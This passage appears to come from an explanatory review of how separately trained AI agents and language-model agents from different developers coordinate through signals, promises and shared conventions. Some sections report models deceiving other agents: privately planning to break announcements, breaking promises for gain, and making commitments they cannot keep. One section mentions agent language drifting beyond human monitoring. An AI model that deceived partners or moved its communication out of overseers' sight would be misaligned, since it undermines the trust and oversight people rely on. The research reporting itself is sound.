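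Both differences are necessary for one code to cost less than the other. If the restaurants had the table equally often, each code would cost 1/2, and if both signals were free, each would cost nothing.

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, tried this with simulated robot arms. The sender conveys a meaning, such as "yes" or "turn left", by moving an arm with four joints, and the receiver watches and names the meaning. Training rewards correct answers and penalises effort. The meanings have unequal frequencies. With five meanings, these are about 44, 22, 14, 11 and 9 per cent, so a receiver that always names the most common one scores 44 per cent without watching the arm.

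They also ran a simpler version in which the sender chooses from a list of signals. With ten signals that each took a different amount of effort, pairs scored 97 per cent in self-play with or without a penalty for effort. In cross-play they scored 15 per cent without the penalty and 58 per cent with it. With 17 signals that shared only five levels of effort, they scored 20 per cent in cross-play without the penalty and 35 per cent with it, both below the 44 per cent a receiver could score by ignoring the stranger's signals.

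The arms were harder. With ten meanings, no receiver could reliably read a sender from another run. Bullard and colleagues therefore trained new receivers on the movements of eight senders and tested them on two others. Such a receiver is not a complete stranger, since it has learned from senders trained in the same way. The ranges below cover two ways of training the original pairs:

| Number of meanings | Always naming the most common meaning | New receiver sees the whole movement | New receiver sees only the energy used |
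|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 67% | 67–75% | 97–99.7% |
| **5** | 44% | 37–44% | 60–76% |
| **10** | 34% | 30–34% | 55–61% |

The senders had largely learned to use effort as a code, but the receivers didn't discover that effort was the part of the movement to watch. The receivers succeeded once the researchers removed everything else.

Receivers still misread many signals when there were five or ten meanings. Swapping the signals for the two most common of five meanings raises the average effort by 0.22 times the difference in effort between them. Swapping the signals for the two rarest raises it by only 0.02 times the difference, so training does little to correct the mistake. Bullard and colleagues saw the rarer meanings change places repeatedly during training and sometimes end in the wrong order. They then trained senders to save effort on every meaning before teaching them to communicate.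 In one condition, this raised the ten-meaning score from 30 to 56 per cent for receivers that saw the whole movement, but it helped little elsewhere.

### Finding out which signals are interchangeable

When several signals take the same effort to send, each pair of agents chooses among them arbitrarily. To avoid this, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* proposed randomly swapping interchangeable signals between sender and receiver during training. A code that gives "blip" and "blop" different meanings then fails half the time, so agents learn to treat the two as one signal. But the designers must know in advance which signals are interchangeable.

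Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, found a way to learn this from the agents' own disagreements. If two codes differ only by an arbitrary choice, training is equally likely to produce either, so a comparison of separate runs can reveal the choice. Their method, called QED, works as follows:

1. Train many pairs separately and keep only the best.
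2. For each two pairs, search for a relabelling that turns one pair's code into the other's. If a relabelling fits closely enough, add it to a list.
3. Train new pairs while randomly applying the relabellings on the list, as other-play does.
4. Repeat until cross-play scores are about as high as self-play scores.

The test of QED used a task with 17 signals and five meanings. One signal had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. In the best code for strangers, the lowest-cost signal stands for the most common meaning, the four signals in the next lowest-cost group are synonyms for the second most common, and so on.

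| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Always naming the most common meaning** | 44% | 44% |
| **Self-play** | 95% | 24% |
| **Self-play, keeping only the best pairs** | 96% | 57% |
| **Other-play, with the interchangeable signals given** | 93% | 93% |
| **QED** | 93% | 93% |

QED scores two points lower than ordinary training in self-play but 69 points higher in cross-play. QED isn't always necessary. When each of ten signals had its own cost, there was a single best code, and pairs trained by self-play reached 96 per cent with partners they hadn't trained with, once the researchers discarded the weaker pairs.

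The independent agents can agree because their messages cost something and because everyone's training involves the same costs. Bullard and colleagues state this condition themselves, and contrast their game with cheap talk, where the coding is arbitrary. They also removed each condition in turn and measured cross-play again:

| | Equally common meanings | Unequally common meanings |
|---|---|---|
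| **Always naming the most common meaning** | 20% | 44% |
| **QED with free signals** | 20% | 27% |
| **QED with costly signals** | 20% | 93% |

The row for free signals is the cheap-talk case. QED puts every signal into one group, so no signal can carry a meaning, as the symmetry constraint implies. The 27 per cent is close to the 28 per cent that a receiver would get by guessing at random, naming each meaning as often as it occurs (0.44² + 0.22² + 0.14² + 0.11² + 0.09²).

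The networks were very small, and they used five meanings and one signal per round. Bullard and colleagues also warn that if the pairs in step 1 have learned poor codes, the method may list signals as interchangeable when they aren't.

### Learning the code during the encounter

Agents can also keep their signals free if they learn to work out a new partner's code instead of memorising one. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, distinguish a code fixed during training and used in every encounter from one that two agents establish within a single encounter. They formally define a code as arising within the encounter if hearing a symbol again increases the information in the listener's memory about the observation that came with it earlier.

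Their game has a teacher, a student, three possible observations and five symbols. In each of three lessons, both agents see the same observation and the teacher sends a symbol. Then the teacher alone sees one of the observations again and sends another symbol, and the student has to name the observation.

There are 60 codes that give each observation its own symbol, so two training runs are unlikely to settle on the same one. But a student that looks up what it saw when it last heard a symbol will understand all 60. Ordinary self-play training didn't produce such students. Six agents trained this way all scored perfectly when paired with themselves, but they scored 39 per cent in 30 encounters with strangers, against 33 per cent for guessing. They had memorised fixed codes and ignored the lessons.

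Cope and Schoots changed the training in two ways to make memorised codes useless:

- **Message mutation.** With some probability, the program replaces the teacher's symbol with a random one. The teacher has to keep track of which symbols the student received, and use those in the test.
- **Channel permutation.** In each game, the program shuffles the symbols and keeps them shuffled the same way until the game ends. The teacher can go on using its own code, but the student hears a different one in every game.

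They also confronted agents with random codes to see whether teachers and students would follow them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Score with strangers | Student follows a random code | Teacher follows a random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| **Channel permutation** | 96% | 1 | 0 |
| **Mutation of 30% of symbols** | 98% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| **Mutation of every symbol** | 49% | 1 | 1 |

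When the program replaced every symbol, teachers didn't have to learn to use different symbols for different observations, so their lessons were ambiguous. Permutation doesn't have this trade-off, but it took longer to train. Mutation needed a training signal that explicitly rewarded following the code from the lessons. Cope and Schoots don't expect a mutation rate of 30 per cent to be the best in other games.

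Permuting all the symbols is a form of other-play. Here it leads to understanding, whereas QED with costless signals leads only to guessing, because during lessons the teacher and student see the same thing while the teacher speaks. It is as if Susan and Roberto drove past each restaurant together and she named it. What she says then depends on which restaurant is which, so the derivation for the restaurant game no longer applies, even though the words are still costless.

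The agents do start with one convention, which is that the student assumes a symbol means the same in the test as it did in the lesson. A speaker of Goyal and Janssen's TOTTOM language might not assume this. Both agents learned the convention, and the order of lessons and test, from the same training game.

### What has changed since

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not enabled agents to understand each other's costless, arbitrary symbols at a first meeting without such lessons. Researchers have instead measured this failure in more realistic tasks and tested other things that strangers might share.

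In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) simulated an aerial observer that sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle that must drive there. At each step, the observer sends one of four symbols of equal length. Over 25 runs, pairs that had learned together succeeded 98 per cent of the time. In all 600 combinations of agents from different runs, they succeeded 14 per cent of the time. A simple controller that received no messages succeeded 24 per cent of the time, so messages from an unfamiliar partner were again worse than none.

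The best dictionary Chauhan and Bera found for each combination closed about 17 per cent of the gap between self-play and cross-play. A dictionary would be enough if the codes differed only in which symbol stood for which sector, but the symbols carried a mixture of the goal's sector and the direction in which the vehicle should steer, and different runs may mix these differently. This is a problem for methods like QED, which look for relabellings that turn one code into another. Separate dictionaries for different stages of the task did slightly worse, probably because the later stages had too little data. Chauhan and Bera used only one family of learning algorithms.

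In a harder task, two arms move a shared object and only one agent knows the target. Agents that had to invent a code succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent in silence and 94 per cent with a four-symbol code written by the researchers. When a new sender learned with a receiver that already understood the researchers' code, the pair succeeded 86 per cent of the time. These agents had also inherited movement skills and trained for twice as long, but the result fits Argiento and colleagues' suggestion that one player should keep a code fixed while the other adapts.

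Muglich and colleagues widened the set of choices that training can treat as arbitrary. In one of their examples, agents get a point immediately if they match on one action and a point one step later if they match on the other. Swapping the actions changes when the point arrives but not the total reward, so separate training runs can still settle on different actions. Like QED, their method learns such equivalences from trained agents. They report that separately trained agents coordinate better with this method than when they account only for relabellings that leave the game exactly the same.

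Resemblance has produced a larger improvement. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, had senders draw a picture for a receiver that then chose among ten images. The sender and receiver saw different examples of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten sevens. Kim trained 16 groups of agents without any contact between groups and then tested senders from one group with receivers from another:

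| Images | Agents per group | Success within the group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | 1 | 95% | 23% |
| **Handwritten digits** | 256 | 95% | 90% |
| **Objects and animals** | 1 | 60% | 16% |
| **Objects and animals** | 64 | 60% | 46% |

An agent with many partners can't rely on the habits of any one of them. In larger groups, the drawings came closer to simple likenesses of their targets, and senders whose drawings were closer to such likenesses did better with strangers. Groups with many senders and one receiver, or one sender and many receivers, improved much less. The drawings still looked abstract to people. The groups also used the same network design and set of images, so they had more in common than agents from different laboratories might.

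*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) also finds that agents can succeed without sharing a meaning. In a group of three agents, senders' intentions were met only 56 per cent of the time early in training and 94 per cent after 5,000 rounds. After a fourth agent joined, the group returned to near-perfect play only through further training together.

Agents can also coordinate by watching each other. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), two agents must pick the same card out of five without exchanging messages. Agents trained by self-play settle on arbitrary cards, while other-play gives them no shared basis for choosing one. The paper's method extends other-play by training each agent to respond to what its partner is attending to, so attention works like pointing.

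Most of these tests compare runs of one program, but agents built by different teams would also differ in their code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether that matters. They wrote 22 versions of other-play that varied details such as the network type and the learning schedule, and trained eight runs of each on a cooperative game called Yokai. They discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with familiar partners. Agents from the other 11 scored 4.89 on average with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

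One research group wrote all the versions, and the result covers one game and one learning algorithm. Every agent used other-play. In this kind of test, the developers are not allowed to compare codes or random numbers, but they must agree beforehand on how to train their agents.

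## Language-model agents from different developers

Agents built on language models start with English, unlike the agents in the previous section, whose signals meant nothing at first. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. Developers train their models separately, but on much of the same public writing. Models from Meta and Alibaba should therefore both take "stag" to mean a deer, whereas two runs of an urn program can give "blip" opposite meanings.

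Farrell and Rabin's assumption that players share a rich language therefore fits these agents fairly well. They should have much less trouble understanding each other than agents that invent their own codes, so the larger obstacle is that they may not believe each other.

### What shared text supplies

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models from different developers (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) play a four-player stag hunt. Before each round, every model broadcast one word of its own choice. The experiments with human players had offered only a short list of messages.

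"Stag" made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some models tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which worked less well. Madmoun and Lahlou think this is because those words don't name an action. Four separately trained models settled on the same word without arranging it, though the game's instructions helped by giving every player the same names for the actions, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare".

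Shared text may also supply focal points. Copies of one model have the most in common, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested how well they coordinate without messages when they know their partner is a copy. In most types of two-player game, several models did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark. The open-weight models did worse than the benchmark in the battle of the sexes and in games where the players have to choose different actions, perhaps because both copies lean towards the same action. Most models also fell below the benchmark in team games with three actions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies focal points across different models, warns that models may differ in what they find salient. Two models could then fail to coordinate even if each is competent by itself.

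English doesn't completely solve the restaurant puzzle. If Susan and Roberto were agents that knew the three restaurants only by numbers their own companies had assigned at random, they would still meet only one time in three. If both could also see an address or a menu, they could describe a restaurant to each other and agree to meet there. Agents that learned from human text will usually have such a description.

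### What message standards fix

Developers have also agreed on standards for the messages themselves. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for communication between agents from different vendors, and it aims to give them "a common language and interaction model". The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The foundation's guide to version 1.0 lists four things that the protocol standardises:

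- **Agent Card:** a file that identifies an agent, lists its abilities, and gives its address and login requirements.
- **Task:** a unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history.
- **Message:** a set of parts, each containing text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
- **Artifact:** whatever the task produced.

This common language mostly standardizes the form of messages. The receiver can tell which part of a message is text, but the sender can write anything in that part, and the text's meaning comes from English. A web address helps Susan and Roberto more, because a link to a restaurant's page identifies the restaurant much as pointing would.

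A2A would carry a promise to hunt stag as ordinary text. An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, not what it intends to do on a particular occasion. None of the four objects obliges an agent to keep a promise or penalizes it for breaking one, so a promise sent through A2A is still cheap talk. A2A's principle of "opaque execution" also means agents don't need to share their internal thoughts or plans, so Calliope would see Artemis's promise but not the plan behind it.

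The Model Context Protocol instead connects applications that use AI models to outside tools and data. Its *Architecture* (2026) describes self-contained requests that each carry their own protocol version. According to the protocol's changelog (2026), the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake, and each request now also lists what the client can do.

Goyal and Janssen pointed out that two bilingual speakers still have to work out which language the other is using. A version number in every request solves this problem for message formats, but only because developers agreed in advance where to put the number and how to read it. People made standards like these by explicit agreement in a language they already had, so the standards extend a shared language but don't explain how one could begin.

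*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they have no means of doing in the setting where their developers deployed them. Such a promise is faulty when made, whatever the agent does later. An accurate Agent Card, which declares an agent's abilities, would let a listener notice the problem, but it would not reveal that a hunter who is able to hunt stag will go after rabbits instead.

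### Misunderstanding in a shared language

Agents that share a vocabulary can still fail to understand each other. In *PARLEY* (2026), pairs of language models solved puzzles that required cooperation. Ambiguous, wordy or redundant messages that didn't produce a shared understanding accounted for 17.4 per cent of failures. These failures were most common when agents had to describe pictures to each other. In one case, the agents didn't establish which objects they still had to find. One submitted "pink flip-flop" as a missing item, learned that this was wrong and submitted it again, while its partner described the remaining differences only vaguely.

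Agents may also work in different human languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) compared groups that communicated only in English with otherwise identical groups whose members each worked in a different language, such as Mandarin, Greek or Quechua. Scores varied with the language. The paper argues that agents in different languages may not reason or communicate compatibly even when they use the same model, so agents from the same developer may not use language the same way either.

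One response is to test whether agents use words in the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a procedure in which agents apply terms to the same events. The procedure certifies a term if their disagreement stays within a set limit, and the agents then reason only with certified terms. Later tests detect terms whose use has drifted. The procedure reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations, but by only 51 per cent with fine-tuned language models. As in Cope and Schoots's lessons, the agents need something they can both observe before they can compare their words.

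Agents that begin in English may drift away from it. *GlossoGen* (2026) provides scenarios, including an emergency response, for studying how the language of cooperating models changes over many rounds. The main risk it addresses is that people may become unable to monitor what the agents tell each other. An agent from another developer that joins later could also have trouble understanding them.

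*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that the difficulty may be smaller for similar models. A sender describes an image, and a receiver that has developed its own vocabulary from the same images picks it out from several candidates. When prompted to, the models produced language variants that could be more efficient than ordinary language, and other models often understood these better than people did. The separately trained networks in the previous section did badly on a similar task. Models with a similar design and training may coin similar words, which would explain the difference, but the result doesn't show that models from different developers would do the same.

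### Conventions that nobody proposed

Groups of language models can also settle on a convention by playing repeatedly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied groups of 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

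Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and all reached a consensus on one letter. Three did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 reached consensus at a similar speed.

In a simpler version with two letters, agents using Llama 3.1 that matched their partner in their first interaction then kept the same letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that failed to match switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. This is close to Lewis's account of how precedent can create a convention without an agreement. But the agents exchanged no messages before choosing, and they all read the same letters, so they had the shared names that Susan and Roberto lack. The experiment shows how a convention can grow from repeated play, but not whether talk could create one at a first meeting.

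Some letters were more likely to win than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A. A preference could also appear without any initial bias. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M first picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, a negligible difference. By the third interaction this had risen to 56.3 per cent, because the agents responded to the two letters differently, and continued play strengthened the preference.

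Different models favoured different letters, and their conventions were not equally stable. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to make a group give up its convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Since every group consisted of copies of a single model, the results don't show what would happen if models from different developers met, which Ashery and colleagues leave to future work.

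### Stag hunts where lying brings no reward

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, each of the four players gets 10 if they all hunt stag. A player who hunts rabbit gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts stag gets 0 unless everyone else does too. A rabbit hunter therefore gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply.

The game also requires much less confidence than Aumann's. Hunting stag is worthwhile if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that all three other players will. If they choose independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag, because 0.67 cubed is about 0.3.

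The group of models from four developers had a cooperation rate of 0 per cent without messages and 96.7 per cent with one word from each model. In groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. The paired groups' higher rate without messages suggests that models from the same family have more in common before they talk, though Madmoun and Lahlou don't state clearly how many games these rates represent.

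Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a game in which four players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other. When the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but reduced average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. Models that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot grew by a factor of 4, every model contributed everything after talking.

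They repeated the second version with three OpenAI models, again found perfect cooperation after messages, and took this as confirmation that their findings extend to more advanced models. But with four players and a factor of 4, a player gets back exactly one token for each token contributed. Players therefore lose nothing by keeping a promise to contribute, so the result is weak evidence about promises that involve a risk.

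El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, ran 20 five-round games of the same stag hunt, with messages, using the same four models. All four models hunted stag together in 77 per cent of rounds. The share of individual models hunting stag fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 85 per cent in the fifth, even though these games had no planted liar.

El Mir and colleagues then replaced one player with a program that always announced "stag" but hunted rabbits. The remaining models hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second. Their responses to the lie differed sharply between developers. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to rabbits for the rest of the game every time (13 out of 13 games and 19 out of 19), while Qwen and Llama did so in only 2 games out of 15 and 3 out of 13.

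When OpenAI's GPT-4o joined the group, it sometimes hunted rabbits in the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. It did this in 8 of 13 games in one group and 4 of 14 in another. In one of these games, every player had announced "stag", but with different capitalization. GPT-4o treated the differences as a possible sign of uncertainty in its written reasoning and chose the safe option, rabbits.

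Instructions can also create doubt. In another version, each model saw messages from only two of the other three players. All four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds when the instructions mentioned this, and in 100 per cent when they didn't. El Mir and colleagues suggest that models told about hidden players worry about those players' intentions. However, the first set of instructions also prompted models to consider what unseen players might have said and whether cooperating was safe, while the second left out the number of players. Even when every model could see every message, the rate was 70 per cent with the first set and 100 per cent with the second, so some of the difference must come from the wording.

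### A stag hunt where lying pays

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used payoffs with Aumann's structure. Two stag hunters get 5 each and two rabbit hunters get 1 each. A lone stag hunter gets 0 while the partner gets 3, so a rabbit hunter gains 2 points if the partner believes a false promise. But stag is worth hunting if

5*p* ≥ 3*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, *p* ≥ 1/3.

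A player with no idea what the partner will do should hunt stag even without the promise, so the promise makes little difference. In Aumann's own game, the same player should hunt rabbits.

Each pair consisted of two copies of one small model and played ten rounds. In one condition, both players sent a sentence before each round. Lorè and colleagues ran 100 pairs in each of six settings, such as business or international relations, which makes about 600 pairs for each model and condition. These are the shares of choices that were for stag:

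| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 48% | 92% |
| **Granite 3.3 8B** | 57% | 86% |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | 87% | 86% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 91% | 92% |

Messages helped Qwen and Granite, the two models that did badly without them. Without messages, 88 per cent of Qwen agents and 66 per cent of Granite agents switched between stag and rabbits after every round. Messages broke this pattern, but not necessarily by making promises credible. Averaged over all four games, a message from the partner reduced Qwen's expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text about the sky and grass reduced it by 7.4. For Granite, the partner's latest message had almost no immediate effect.

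The models also responded to talk in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds without messages and 72 per cent with them. Charness's human senders promised to cooperate in that game and then nearly always defected. The comparison isn't exact, because his subjects changed partners while the models played ten rounds with the same partner. Still, since talk made the models more cooperative in both games, the results don't show whether a promise in the stag hunt is credible because it is self-committing.

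The results of the three studies are easier to compare side by side. For El Mir and colleagues and Lorè and colleagues, the rates measure how often everyone hunted stag.

| Study | Players | Does lying pay? | Confidence needed in the other players | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Madmoun and Lahlou** | Four developers | No | 30% | 0% | 96.7% |
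| **Madmoun and Lahlou** | Two pairs, each from one model family | No | 30% | 52.2% | 100% |
| **El Mir and colleagues** | Four developers | No | 30% | Not tested | 77% |
| **Lorè and colleagues** | Two copies of one model | Yes | 33% | 56% | 83% |

With messages, individual models hunted stag about 89 per cent of the time, both in El Mir and colleagues' games without a planted liar and in Lorè and colleagues' games. That is far more often than was needed to make hunting stag worthwhile for their partners. With Aumann's payoffs, the threshold would be 87.5 per cent, so the same rate would barely justify hunting stag. The rate would probably also be lower, because each player would have more reason to play safe.

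### Different views of what a promise is

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether models from different developers rely on each other's announcements. They had three frontier models play six repeated games, both in groups where every agent used the same model and in mixed groups. In each of ten rounds, every agent formed a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

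Agents often broke their announcements. In the conditions with the most deception, they had privately planned more than 90 per cent of these breaches. Honesty depended on the game as well as the model, since the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also found that, in one-shot games, frontier models readily break public promises when it benefits them. Aumann's argument predicts this behaviour, which gives a listener good reason to ask what the speaker stands to gain.

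Shi and colleagues also found that some models in the mixed groups treated announcements as binding commitments, while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that people who combine models from different providers can't assume the models interpret announcements the same way, and should test the combination before using it.

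This problem falls between failing to understand a message and failing to believe it. The models can read each other's sentences but follow different conventions about what a sentence commits its speaker to. In a stag hunt, this has the same effect as a code that the players only partly share. Suppose that some possible partners treat "I will hunt stag" as binding, while the rest say it but hunt stag only half the time. With Aumann's payoffs, Calliope should act on the promise only if at least three quarters of them treat it as binding. In the stag hunt of Lorè and colleagues, she could hunt stag even if none of them treated it as binding.

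Models also differ on when a promise ends. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models and those that reason at length dropped promises when anyone told them to, and nearly all models took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. Giving the models an explicit rule about who may release a promise corrected some of these mistakes. English speakers mostly know this rule without being told, but learning from their text evidently didn't teach the models to apply it.

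The strict version of the puzzle is largely moot for language models. They learned from text the conventions of English that people had developed over a long history, so a model from one developer can say "stag" to a model from another and be understood. Shared vocabulary is therefore a smaller concern for coordination between such agents than incentives, trust and the conventions of promising. The evidence gives less reason for confidence about these, especially when models from different developers interact.

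No published experiment appears to have had models from different developers play Aumann's version of the stag hunt both with and without messages. The groups of models from different developers played a version in which lying brought no reward, and the pairs that could gain by lying were copies of one model. No one appears to have tested models from different developers with private names for equally good restaurants either, a case where the derivation predicts that even fluent English will not help. A direct test of Aumann's argument would pair every model with every other for a single hunt at payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, let both write freely beforehand, and count how often each model promises to hunt stag, keeps that promise, and acts on its partner's promise.
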